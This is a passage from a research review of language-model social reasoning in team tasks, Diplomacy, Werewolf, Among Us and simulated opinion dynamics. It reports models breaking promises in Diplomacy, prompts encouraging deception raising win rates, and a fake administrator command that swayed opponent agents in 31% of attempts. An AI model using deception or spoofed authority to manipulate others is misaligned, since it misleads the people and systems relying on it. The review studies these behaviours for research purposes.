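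Other cases look more like poor attention to instructions. One agent learned from an error message that it could write to only one partner. It sent that partner a minor fact about a chest, then tried again to write to the blocked partner, and never passed on the table number the team needed. In another task, the shared goal required an open fridge, while one agent's private goal required it closed. The agent announced it would close the fridge and did so. Juneja and colleagues count this as a failure to foresee how teammates would respond, but the agent was also following one of two contradictory instructions.

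A variation in how the tasks were written gives better evidence that coordination matters. When the private facts could include advice, such as whom to ask and where to pass on the answer, the average pass rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%. Agents evidently do better when they don't have to work out the communication plan themselves, though more than half of the attempts still failed.

### Separating navigation from social reasoning

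Making every secret public is one way to rule out navigation as the cause of failure. *SocialGrid* (Shindo, Lin and colleagues, April 2026) used a different control. Its game, modelled on *Among Us*, takes place on a grid of rooms. Crew members have to reach and complete tasks, while hidden impostors sabotage the work and eliminate them. The players can't talk, so crew members have to use what they have seen to decide whom to vote out.

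Shindo and colleagues first removed the impostors to see whether the models could do the basic tasks. GPT-OSS-120B, the strongest open model they tested, completed only about half of its tasks, and agents often paced back and forth or got stuck at doors. A low score in the full game would therefore be weak evidence about social reasoning. When the researchers added a route planner that suggested each agent's next step, GPT-OSS-120B completed every task, so most of its trouble had been with navigation.

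One experiment kept the route planner on and brought back the impostors, two among seven players. A crew member voting at random among the other six would pick an impostor 33% of the time. The six models averaged 29.9%, and the larger ones weren't reliably better. In a separate test, increasing the number of rooms from 4 to 16 lowered task performance from 0.46 to 0.30 but left voting accuracy near chance. Navigation and voting seem to be separate abilities, so fixing navigation doesn't fix the voting.

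The votes may have been poor partly because the models lacked good evidence. In 15.7% of about 64,000 votes, the model had seen nothing that helped it decide. Many others relied on weak clues such as erratic movement, and these votes were right 43.9% of the time, so the clues had some value. Chance-level voting shows bad reasoning only to the extent that the models had better evidence to use. Impostors also won about 93% of games, and Shindo and colleagues acknowledge that the game's rules could partly explain this.

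*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, October 2026) separates the kinds of information that partners have about each other. A robot and a simulated person, both controlled by language models, worked on 1,000 household tasks without exchanging messages. The researchers independently varied whether each agent could see what its partner was doing when they were in the same room, whether the two pooled their knowledge of where objects were, and whether each agent was told to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own. They tested all eight combinations on four models.

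All four models wasted less effort when they could see their partner. Unnecessary rearrangements fell from 44.3% to 33.0% of actions for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and from 38.2% to 28.1% for DeepSeek V3.2. Pooling knowledge about objects mainly saved time, shortening episodes by about a quarter for both. These two models completed around 80% of the tasks even without the extra information, so such agents are capable of the household work itself.

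But the instruction to predict the partner lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons, by between 2.1 and 7.1 percentage points, even though the agents now mentioned their partners far more often. Even the best model named the correct type of next action only about 35% of the time, and an agent that wrongly expects its partner to do a job may leave it undone. For DeepSeek V3.2, the drop in success rate shrank from 7.1 to 2.4 points as additional information made its predictions more accurate. The instruction also made the prompt longer, which may explain some of the drop. Still, the obvious weakness here is in literal theory of mind, as it was for GPT-5.4 in hide-and-seek.

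*Theory of Scene* (2026) describes another problem, which arises when identical agents try to predict each other. If they act at the same time without communicating, they fail both to divide up targets and to agree on a common one. For instance, if each expects the other to take the nearer object, both may leave it alone. The paper recommends that such agents reason from the scene they share instead of predicting each other.

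### Conversations written by a single model

Simulated conversations can hide these difficulties. In *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 and Mixtral acted out social situations, such as haggling over furniture or finding out whether two strangers have a friend in common. In one version, a single model received both characters' secrets and goals and wrote the whole conversation. In another, two models each played one character and received only that character's private information. A third version also used two models, but each received the other character's secrets as well.

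Characters reached their goals much more often when one model wrote all of them than when separate models each played one. When the task was to find a mutual friend, two models that could see each other's private information did about as well as the single model, so missing information explains most of the difference on that task. The single model also named the friend suspiciously early, since real strangers would have to ask each other questions first. The name came up 13% of the way through the conversation on average, compared with 39% for separate models.

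In bargaining, by contrast, separate models fell short of the single writer even when they could see each other's secrets. The single writer made its characters agree to a sale in 94% of conversations, while separate models with private information agreed in 30%. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on conversations by an all-knowing writer, its separate agents closed 93% of sales but hardly improved at finding common friends. They had apparently learned to be agreeable, and to name a friend as if they already knew the answer. GPT-4 did the scoring, and an agent can get a high goal score from an easy deal as well as from good negotiation.

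The models in that study are long out of date, but newer models also had difficulty handling private information. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (May 2026) scored agents in group conversations on sharing useful facts, asking for missing ones, coordinating and protecting private information. GPT-5, the best of the six models, had a combined score of 62%.

### Writing down who knows what

One remedy is to record each person's view before answering or acting. In *Social World Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn a story into a series of steps. Each step lists the state of the surroundings and what each person sees, thinks and does. In their example, a mother who has banned video games walks into the hall and finds her daughter playing. The model records that the daughter is nervous, that the mother has seen the game and is disappointed, and that the mother then leaves. A second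 model uses both the story and the record to answer questions that the first model doesn't see.

The largest gains were on FANToM, a test built from conversations in which people come and go and so miss parts of what others say. A model gets credit only if it answers every question about a conversation correctly. With the record, OpenAI's o1 improved from 41.5% to 62.3%, and the average across seven models rose from 38.5% to 49.6%. On a reworded set of moved-object stories, the average rose from 83.7% to 90.4%. Strong models sometimes did slightly worse with the record, as when o3 fell from 99.8% to 98.3% on the original moved-object stories.

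In the main test, o3 wrote the records, so weaker models may have benefited just from its better reasoning. To check this, the researchers also had weaker models write the records. The smaller o3-mini alone answered only about 82% of the reworded stories correctly, but its records raised o1's score from about 84% to 94%. Writing things down evidently helps even without a stronger model's reasoning. It also seems to be a somewhat different skill from answering questions.

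The researchers then tried the idea in live role-play. An agent proposed a reply, another model predicted how the other person would take it, and the agent could revise the reply before sending it. This raised the agents' goal scores by up to 18%, with larger gains in competitive situations than in cooperative ones. But the benefit depended on which models were paired, and Llama 4 Maverick did worse with predictions from o1.

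In the household experiment, by contrast, asking for predictions nearly always hurt performance. Wrong predictions may do less harm in conversation, because the partner replies immediately and the agent can correct itself, whereas a robot that wrongly leaves a job to its partner may never find out. A written record also can't supply facts that nobody has passed on. It might have reminded Agent A that B didn't know about cabinet 43, but B could not have worked out the number from any record of what B had seen.

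More capable models may need less of this help. In *DialToM*, Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a description of a speaker's beliefs, feelings and intentions, without the conversation itself, and asked them to choose among four possible continuations. Most models scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing, although they were good at inferring mental states from a conversation. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 83%. Adding its written reasoning to weaker models' prompts raised their scores by up to 76 percentage points, so those models could use a good analysis even if they couldn't produce one.

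A professional expert answered all of a 20-question sample correctly, so the task is possible, though the researchers had already discarded nearly half of the original questions because human checkers couldn't agree on them. Yadav and colleagues call this a test of functional theory of mind, but it still tests literal theory of mind by Riemer and colleagues' definition, because the model only predicts what other people will say. Gemini 3 Pro's score is strong evidence that a model can infer likely behaviour from a state of mind, but the model never had to decide what to tell a partner, or when.

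## Diplomacy and other games of shifting alliances

An agent with a single partner or rival has one relationship to track. A group of *n* players has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and twice as many attitudes, because A can trust B without B trusting A. Seven players therefore form 21 pairs and hold 42 attitudes. Six of these are a given player's own, six are the others' attitudes towards it, and the remaining thirty are between other players, who mostly talk where it can't listen.

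These attitudes also affect one another. Suppose France promises to help England and attacks it instead. England learns not to trust France, and so does Germany, which saw the attack and may be relying on a French promise of its own. England now needs a new ally and may accept terms from Germany that it refused a year earlier. A single move can make several of an agent's estimates outdated, including some about players who did nothing.

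The board game Diplomacy is built around the problem of modelling other actors. Seven players each control a European power in the early twentieth century and compete for 34 supply centres, which determine how many armies and fleets a player can keep. Whoever holds 18 wins. Each turn, the players negotiate in private, then submit orders that all take effect at once. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province normally needs support from another unit, which can belong to another player. Promises of support aren't binding, and a player learns whether one was kept only after committing its own orders.

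### Cicero and its planner

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented Cicero, a program from Meta that negotiated with people in ordinary English. Earlier programs had learned to beat the best humans at chess and Go by playing against copies of themselves. A Diplomacy program trained the same way had achieved superhuman results in two-player versions but had done poorly among several humans, because its play didn't fit what human allies expected.

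Cicero therefore combined a language model with a separate planner. The planner first predicted what every player would do, given the board and the messages so far. According to Meta AI, it also predicted what the other players expected Cicero to do, much like the recursive opponents in hide-and-seek. It then searched for orders with a higher expected value, penalizing those that strayed too far from how people play.

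Cicero based its messages on an "intent", a set of orders for itself and for the player it was talking to. It chose the partner's move that was best for Cicero among those the partner seemed reasonably likely to make. The language model wrote a message to fit the intent, and filters removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or gave too much away. Cicero recomputed its intents whenever it sent or received a message.

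The language model had only 2.7 billion weights, and it didn't have to work out the strategy. It was trained on dialogue from about 40,000 human games. The researchers had to label each message with the orders it seemed to point to. They couldn't use the orders players actually gave afterward, because the sender might have been lying or might have changed plans. Expert players judged 93% of messages consistent with the plan when the model was given the intended orders, compared with 83% when it wasn't.

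Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was more than double that of the human players, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

It's less clear how much of this success came from social skill. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis that credits Cicero's results mainly to better strategy rather than communication. Meta's related program Diplodocus also impressed experts, playing a version of the game without any talking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which includes the views of professional players, describes how Diplodocus played Germany, traditionally a land power, mainly with fleets in the early game.

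### General models at the board

Cicero was built specifically for Diplomacy, but Duffy and colleagues wrote a harness that lets any general language model play the game without special training. The harness describes the board in text, lists the legal moves, and shows each unit's nearest enemies and the nearest centres it could take. The model also keeps a private diary and rates every other power on a five-step scale from enemy to ally.

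In the main test, in 2025, the model under study played France in 20 games. Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion weights from the French company Mistral, played all six opponents. Each turn had three rounds of negotiation, and games ended by 1925. The score was

years survived + supply centres + (1925 − year of victory, if the model won)

Judging by the published scores, years seem to count from 1900. If France survives to 1925 with 10 centres, it scores 25 + 10 = 35. If it wins in 1915 with 18 centres, it scores 25 + 18 + 10 = 53. France starts with three centres, so surviving to 1925 without gaining any scores 28. The weakest model listed, Google's Gemma 3 12B, averaged 29.4. The two best, o3 and Kimi K2, averaged 41.2 and 40.6.

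Many of the weaknesses had little to do with other players. The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid. Models also wasted turns. Mistral-Small ordered its units to stay where they were 58.9% of the time, but only 24.1% of the time when the prompt demanded attacks in very strong terms. With the same kind of prompt, Devstral-Small went from winning 3 of 10 games as France to winning 9 of 10. The prompts added no information about the opponents, so its earlier losses probably came mostly from passivity.

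Devstral-Small gave more successful orders when the researchers removed the record of past orders from the prompt it used to choose new ones, because earlier orders tended to influence it. But this also removed the best evidence in that prompt of who had kept their promises.

Rule errors also make the figures on dishonesty harder to interpret. Two copies of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, identified promises made by four models playing France and checked whether the next orders fulfilled them. The share of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2. All four models broke between 66% and 76% of their promises to support another player's units, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues see an emerging sense of strategic cost in this pattern. However, models also get support orders wrong more often than other orders, and the judges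 counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so some of these broken promises may have been attempts to help that the game engine rejected.

### Training a model to plan

If planning is the weak point, fine-tuning on good orders should help. Xu, Chai and colleagues tested this in *DipLLM* (2025), using Diplomacy without negotiation. A player can have up to 34 units with about 26 possible actions each, so choosing all the orders for a turn at once means searching an enormous number of combinations. Their model instead chooses an action for one unit at a time, taking its earlier choices into account.

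For training data, the researchers had an older Diplomacy program play games and used a search algorithm from the same family as Cicero's to estimate the value of the orders. During fine-tuning, an order counted for more if the search had rated it highly. The model thus learned to imitate a planner, instead of consulting one during the game as Cicero does. These are the win rates against six copies of the older program, where a player of equal strength would win about 14%:

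| How the model chooses orders | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Whole turn at once | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One unit at a time | 6.7% | 25.2% |

Fine-tuning did not help until the researchers split the decision into smaller ones. In games among a mixed group of programs, DipLLM won 22.3% of its games and Cicero won 20.5%, with neither searching ahead during play. The researchers estimate that DipLLM needed only 1.5% as much training data as Cicero. But neither program could talk in these games, so the result does not cover negotiation, which Cicero was also built to do. Fine-tuning improved DipLLM's strategy, but the experiment did not test deception because no player had a chance to lie.

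### What negotiation adds

Duffy and colleagues' comparison of o3 with Kimi K2 bears more directly on social skill. Both models usually built large armies, which tends to make the other powers hostile, but o3 stayed on much better terms with its opponents than Kimi K2 did. The researchers suspected that these friendships held o3 back by making it reluctant to take territory from allies. When they repeated the test without negotiation, o3's lead over Kimi K2 rose from 0.65 points (p = 0.79), which is statistically indistinguishable from no lead, to 3.1 points (p = 0.021).

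These results don't establish that o3 plans well but negotiates badly, because a significant lead in one condition and a non-significant lead in the other don't show that the leads differ. If the runs were independent, the published p-values imply standard errors of about 1.3 and 2.4 points. The drop in the lead, 3.1 − 0.65 = 2.45 points, then has a standard error of about 2.8. Even if negotiation had no effect on the lead, a change at least that large would occur by chance nearly 40% of the time.

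Even a real drop would have several possible explanations, such as Kimi K2 gaining from talking or o3 losing by it. Being well liked is also a social achievement of a sort, even if o3 didn't gain territory from it, though these opponents may have been easy to win over. In a separate experiment, six copies of the similarly small Mistral-Small started out as enemies of the tested player. A message with a fake administrator's command improved their attitude in 31% of attempts, while appeals to reason had little success. An agent can exploit that sort of weakness without understanding what its opponents want.

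*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that negotiation matters. It uses a simpler conquest game in which four players, each with a secret goal, can hold private, non-binding negotiations. A mixed group of six models, from GPT-4.1 Mini to Gemini 3.1 Pro, won 22.2% of games on average. The win rate fell to 12.3% when the tested agent could not negotiate but its opponents could, and to 16.7% when it could negotiate with only one partner. Being left out clearly lowers an agent's chances of winning, although a silent player may lose simply because the others make deals at its expense.

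Forty people also played the game against three models at a time. They won 41.5% of their games, and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6% from the same starting positions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Compared with the average agent, both the people and Gemini negotiated with more of their opponents and were more willing to attack opponents they had negotiated with. The average agent promised military support about six times as often per deal as people did. Prompts that told agents to bargain harder or to seek more support raised their win rate to 30.9%, and a prompt that encouraged deception raised it to 32.7%. As in Diplomacy, a few sentences of advice made a large difference, so the agents had been playing below their ability.

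The content of the messages also differs between people and models. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, December 2025) sorted messages by eight tactics, including discussing moves, giving reasons, apologising and building rapport. In human games, all eight correlated weakly with gaining supply centres, and the strongest correlation, for discussing moves, was 0.24. Gaining centres may also lead to more use of these tactics, because more people want to talk to a player who is doing well.

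The researchers then had three fairly small models, with 8 to 24 billion weights, reply to the last message in 1,000 negotiations from human games. All three fell short of people in reassuring the other player and expressing personal thoughts. Fine-tuning on 18,420 messages from human players who went on to gain centres brought the models closer to human style, especially in rapport, compliments and apologies, but reassurance and personal thoughts remained harder. Li and colleagues didn't test whether the fine-tuned models won more often, and a model can learn to sound reassuring without working out which player is worried or why.

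### A player who wants to lose the vote

Hidden-role games need much less planning than Diplomacy, so they show more clearly whether models misread other players. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves who kill a villager each night. Each day, everyone debates and votes on whom to expel. A model can do well as a villager by voting against whoever looks most suspicious, without considering what anyone wants.

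*Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) removed that shortcut by adding a Jester, who wins only by being voted out, in which case everyone else loses. The ten players were six villagers, a doctor who sides with them, two werewolves and the Jester, and the same model played every role. Every player except the Jester was warned not to vote someone out merely for looking suspicious, because that player might be the Jester.

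In 60% to 70% of games, werewolves run by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 helped vote the Jester out on the first day and so lost immediately. The rate was 20% to 30% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 30% to 40% for Llama 3.3 70B, both open models. Each condition had only ten games, but the pattern persisted for GPT-4.1 in about 60 further games in which Mittal shuffled the roles.

As a control, Mittal replaced the Jester with another villager. GPT-4.1's villagers then won all 11 games, compared with 35% when the Jester was present, so they evidently knew the rules and could handle the ordinary game. But they may have lacked the evidence to identify the Jester, which would make some of their trouble with it unavoidable. When another model read the public transcripts and guessed everyone's role, it identified the Jester 25.1% of the time, no better than chance among four roles.

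The werewolves have less of an excuse because they know who their partner is. If anyone else looks very suspicious, that player must be either the Jester or an unlucky innocent, and a werewolf has good reason not to vote for someone who might be the Jester. Players rated the Jester about as suspicious as the werewolves and far more suspicious than the villagers, so such a player was more likely to be the Jester. Here a model does seem to have lost because it ignored what another player wanted. But GPT-4.1 was a weak werewolf even without the Jester, losing all 11 of those games.

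GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models have since competed in ordinary Werewolf on Game Arena, a platform run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top places. Doroshenko (2026) reported in *AI Benchmark Digest* that GPT-5.4 had narrowly overtaken Gemini 3.1 Pro by April 2026. These rankings only compare models with one another, and a model could lead them by reading suspicious behaviour well, so they don't show how the newer models would treat a Jester.

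### Impostors who win without persuading anyone

In a Carnegie Mellon University thesis, *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) measured players' beliefs directly in a text version of *Among Us*, the game on which SocialGrid was modelled. Each game had one or two impostors hidden among the crew, and before each vote the players discussed what they had seen. Before and after each discussion, every player gave the probability that each other player was an impostor. The study covered 8,718 games with 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro.

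In games between different models, models that identified impostors more accurately also won more often as crew (correlation 0.81). Impostors' success was only weakly related to persuasion. Mirakhor scored deception by how far a discussion lowered the crew's suspicion of the impostor. If the crew put the probability that the impostor was guilty at 30% before a discussion and 40% after it, the score is −0.10. When each model played against copies of itself, all 21 had negative average scores, from −0.167 to −0.005. Across different models, an impostor's success correlated only 0.22 with this score, compared with 0.47 for a measure that combines kills and survival.

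Mirakhor concludes that the impostors won by killing and surviving, without deceiving anyone. The negative scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a discussion pools what the witnesses saw, so suspicion of a guilty player should rise on average even if that player lies well. It would be fairer to compare the impostors with one who said nothing. The simulator also checked claims about location against its own records and could mark a statement as a detected lie in the listeners' prompts. Many human liars would fail under those conditions too.

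Who wins depends a lot on the rules. With four crew members and one impostor, the crew won 94% of games between copies of the same model. With a second impostor, the crew won only 46%, although their accuracy score for identifying impostors fell only from 0.87 to 0.75. A lone impostor has to eliminate three crew members before the numbers are equal, while two impostors have to eliminate only two. A crew can therefore lose quickly even if it judges the other players fairly well.

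Other errors look like misreading but start with faulty memory. In an earlier version of the simulator, agents often mentioned rooms they had never visited, and the others treated these claims as evidence. Letting agents write free-form notes didn't help. The rate of such errors was 64.5% per meeting with these notes, compared with 59.8% without any notes. A redesign cut the rate to 7.8%. It gave agents a fixed form for recording where they had been and whom they had seen there, kept what an agent had witnessed separate from what it had only heard, and divided meetings into testimony, cross-examination and final arguments. Without these three stages, the crew's accuracy in voting out impostors fell from 76.2% to 54.5%.

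## Simulated societies compared with human groups

In the games and team tasks so far, an agent did well if it won or finished the job. Social scientists instead ask a language model to play a particular person, and to believe, doubt and give way to others as that person would, mistakes included. A group of such agents could stand in for a group of people, so researchers could test a new kind of news feed or a public campaign without involving anyone real. This works only if the agents change their minds as people do. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) tested this by repeating a human experiment with 12 models.

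### One person replaced at a time

In the original experiment, participants read a true or false statement about a political topic and rated how much they believed it from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). They then saw how some of the others had rated it and could change their own rating. Finally, they chose whom to follow, which affected whose opinions they saw in later rounds.

The replication used the records of 341 participants who had judged statements on immigration or on oil and fuel. Each had completed three rounds, which gave 1,023 cases. The researchers gave each participant a "digital twin", a model whose prompt contained that person's demographic details and personality scores. The twin rated the statement, saw the ratings and reasons the real participant had seen, rated the statement again and chose its contacts. The researchers tested 12 open models from the Gemma,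 Llama, Qwen and gpt-oss families, with 1.7 to 120 billion parameters. Half of them reasoned before answering.

Each twin saw only what its human counterpart had seen, unlike the model in the section on team tasks, which wrote both sides of a conversation and knew everything. But the twins didn't form a society, because other people's ratings came from the human records, so no twin influenced another, and each round started afresh. The experiment tested the individual steps that a simulated society would repeat many times.

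To measure conformity, Proma and colleagues calculated a "social influence" score, the correlation between two quantities:

- the average rating of the people seen − one's own first rating
- one's own second rating − one's own first rating

The score is high if the participants whose first ratings were furthest below the others' then raised them the most. To study how participants chose contacts, the researchers measured the distance between each participant's first rating and the average rating of the people they followed. A short distance is a sign of homophily, the tendency to associate with like-minded people.

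### Starting beliefs, conformity and contacts

The twins' initial beliefs did not match those of the human sample. The researchers measured the gap between two sets of ratings as the average number of points the ratings in one set would have to move to match the other. Two random halves of the human sample were 0.06 points apart, while the models' ratings were between 0.28 and 1.40 points from the human ratings. Individual twins also correlated only weakly with their human counterparts, at 0.31 at best.

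The models that answered directly gave the statements somewhat higher belief ratings than people did, with an average of 2.55 compared with 2.25. The reasoning models averaged only 1.45. Two thirds of the statements were false, and Proma and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models may have been better at identifying them. If so, these models were poor stand-ins for people partly because they were too good at recognizing false statements. To simulate a misinformed voter, a model has to set aside accurate information, as a reader does when predicting where John will look for his cat.

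The models were also more conformist. People had a social influence score of about 0.32, and 11 of the 12 models scored higher, eight of them significantly so. The models changed their ratings by more on average, too. These are the results for people and for seven of the models:

| | Average first rating | Social influence | Distance to chosen contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.25 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
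| Llama 3 8B | 2.39 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.21 | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.06 | 0.55 | 1.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.86 | −0.02 | 1.20 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.80 | 0.45 | 1.04 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.45 | 0.53 | 1.24 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.20 | 0.38 | 1.07 |

Chance variation in the first rating can inflate the conformity score, because both quantities in the correlation subtract that rating. Suppose a twin rates a statement 4 more or less by chance, the people it sees average 2, and it gives a 2 the second time. The gap and the change are both −2, so this looks like conformity even if the twin ignored everyone else. People's ratings also vary by chance, but the researchers ran the models at a setting that makes their answers more varied. A control group of twins that rated each statement twice without seeing other opinions would have shown how much this affects the score.

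The results on contacts are mixed. The average rating of the people a twin followed correlated strongly with the average rating of those its counterpart followed. But both chose from the same list, so even random choices would have produced some correlation, and Proma and colleagues don't report how much. In their figures, seven of the nine models that could complete the task chose contacts further from their own beliefs than people did, and the difference was significant for five. They call this pattern consistent, but Llama 3 8B chose significantly closer contacts than people did.

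Some of the extra distance probably comes from the twins' wrong starting beliefs. For example, a person who rates a statement 2 and follows people who average 2 has a distance of 0, but a twin that starts at 0 and follows the same people has a distance of 2. The two models with the shortest distances, Llama 3 8B and 70B, were also the only two whose starting beliefs didn't differ significantly from people's. Starting beliefs can't be the whole explanation, though, because Llama 3.2 3B had the longest distance despite a fairly human spread of starting beliefs.

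### Why small errors grow in a group

A standard model of how opinions spread, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, shows what happens when such errors repeat. Each person's next opinion is a weighted average of everyone's current opinions, including their own:

next opinion of person *i* = Σ (weight *i* gives to *j*) × (current opinion of *j*), summed over everyone, with weights that add up to 1

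Suppose three people start with opinions of 0, 0.5 and 1, and each gives a weight of 0.9 to their own opinion and 0.05 to each of the others'. The first person moves to 0.9 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.075, the third moves to 0.925, and the second stays at 0.5. The spread between the highest and lowest opinions shrinks from 1 to 0.85, and each further round multiplies it by 0.85. This factor is the weight on one's own opinion minus the weight on each other person's, here 0.9 − 0.05. After ten rounds the spread is 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.20. With weights of 0.5 and 0.25, the factor is 0.25, and almost no disagreement remains after ten rounds.

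| Rounds | Spread with weight 0.9 on oneself | With 0.8 | With 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.000001 |

Suppose that real people give their own opinions a weight of 0.9, while simulated people give theirs 0.8. After one round, the first simulated person's opinion is at 0.15 instead of 0.075. On a scale from 0 to 4, that is a difference of 0.3 points, which is easy to miss in a test of a single step. After ten rounds, the simulated group disagrees only a seventh as much as the real group.

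The choice of contacts also affects whether divisions last. If people give no weight to anyone outside their own camp, the camps can stay apart forever. Agents that pick more distant contacts than people do would tend to dissolve divisions that persist in reality.

### Starting from people's real opinions

A simulation might avoid the first error if it started from people's actual beliefs. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 391 people in the UK and six newer models. The participants gave their opinions on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. They then read three Reddit comments on each topic, gave their opinions again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Each model simulated every participant, with that person's real starting opinion in the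 prompt.

Five of the six models showed no significant overall bias. Their errors for individuals were still considerable, averaging from 0.64 points on a five-point scale for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.82 for GPT-5 mini, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 in between. Llama 3.3 70B, the one biased model, also had the largest error, 0.90. When the models had to work out the starting opinions from demographic details, personality and familiarity with the topic, all six failed to predict either the starting or the final opinions.

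Even with the right starting point, the models made small changes of opinion more often than people, who often kept their original view but sometimes changed it a lot. The models also tended to give too many neutral answers. Their rankings of the comments had almost no correlation with people's, so a model that got a person's final opinion right had probably not identified what persuaded that person.

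In a group, many small changes can have a very different effect from a few large ones. In the three-person example, if the people at 0 and 1 never change their minds, the spread stays at 1 however far the person in the middle moves. A simulation can therefore get the average change right and still predict agreement where stubborn people would keep a real group divided.

Pohl and colleagues also point out that real starting opinions help only in the first round. From the second round on, the agents start from opinions the model produced, and each round may take them further from the conditions in which the simulation worked. The researchers call this risk "simulation drift". Their experiment had only one round, so it gives a reason to expect drift but doesn't measure it.

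### Drift that depends on the model

*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) simulated 20-round discussions in which ten agents, all running on the same model, debated subsidies for electric cars. Each agent had a one-sentence character description, such as a rural mechanic who doubts that electric cars are practical. In every round, the agents read one another's statements, wrote new ones and answered a six-item questionnaire, which scored each agent's position from −1 (against subsidies) to +1 (for them).

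The standard deviation of opinions started at 0.47. By the end it had fallen to 0.36 for Claude Sonnet 5, 0.34 for GPT-4.1, 0.16 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.08 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A researcher could therefore conclude that discussion preserves much of a disagreement or nearly eliminates it, depending on which model they used.

The researchers also ran a control that the digital twins lacked, in which agents answered the questionnaire repeatedly without discussion. Claude Opus 5's agents converged slightly more than with discussion, to 0.14, so discussion explained little of their apparent agreement. GPT-4.1's agents moved apart, to 0.60, so discussion had kept their answers closer together.

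The result was different when the characters held firmer views. The researchers created five strong supporters and five strong opponents of subsidies, and tested five models. Without discussion, every agent stayed on its assigned side. With discussion, all of the GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash agents still did, but only 60% of the Claude Opus 5 agents did. The paper calls this loss of an assigned position "alignment drift", which here has nothing to do with AI safety.

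When agents could choose whom to listen to, those running on GPT-4.1 strongly preferred agents who agreed with them, while those running on Claude Opus 5 had no such preference. The models ranked similarly by how much disagreement remained when the topic was the four-day working week, so these tendencies look fairly stable. However, each condition had only three to five runs. The study shows that the choice of model can determine the outcome, but because it had no human participants, it doesn't show which model behaves most like a group of people.

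### The case for simulation

Anthis and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that LLM social simulations are a promising research method. Simulations are cheap and fast, and they allow experiments that would be unethical or impossible with people, such as exposing a whole community to false rumours.

The digital twins' poor results are also inconclusive, because the models were small or fairly old and the researchers knew little about each person. Proma and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents built from long interviews with 1,000 people reproduced their answers almost as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. Agents may therefore imitate a person better when they have detailed knowledge of that person, rather than just age, education and a personality score.

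Stronger models can also come close to people's average reactions. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, used data from 522 people who had rated the accuracy of political headlines, some of whom had also seen a label with an AI system's verdict on each headline. They calculated how much the labels changed the average rating for each combination of headline, political group and label. The changes in GPT-5.2's ratings correlated 0.86 with the changes in people's ratings and were about the same size. The model also reproduced most of people's tendency to trust headlines from their own political side more.

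Llama 3.2 3B got the direction of many changes right but made them far too large. The labels explained about 17% of the variation in its ratings, compared with about 0.3% in people's. These simulations may be good enough to suggest which headlines are worth testing on people. But one group of people saw labels and a different group didn't, so the comparison is between group averages and can't show whether a model can predict who will change their mind.

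### Robustness and open-ended change

How a researcher writes a prompt can affect a simulation's results as much as the choice of model. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had two agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player earns more by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate. The researchers described the agents as strategic and keen to maximise their payoff, either in plain prose or in a bulleted list. With GPT-5.2, agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the description was bulleted. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

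Formatting choices such as bullet points play no part in any theory of cooperation, so Ye and colleagues want researchers to audit their simulations before drawing conclusions from them. Researchers would state their claim, decide in advance which design choices to vary and which results would uphold the claim, and then report what they found and what they left untested. The audit would be light for a simulation that only suggests an idea, stricter for one meant to explain a social process, and strictest for one that guides policy.

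Ye and colleagues answer several objections. One is that every research method is sensitive to arbitrary choices. They reply that other fields have developed checks for this and simulation needs its own. Another objection is that full audits cost too much. They agree and suggest testing the choices most likely to affect the claim. They also acknowledge that even a robust simulation is weaker evidence than a study of people. For example, DeepSeek V3.2's agents cooperated about equally often with either description, but people might cooperate more or less often than the agents did.

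In *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate*, Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025) appear to demand the opposite. They argue that simulations with fixed tasks and settings can't capture how coalitions form, institutions break down or cultures drift. They want agents and their environment to keep changing each other, and call unpredictability "a feature to be embraced".

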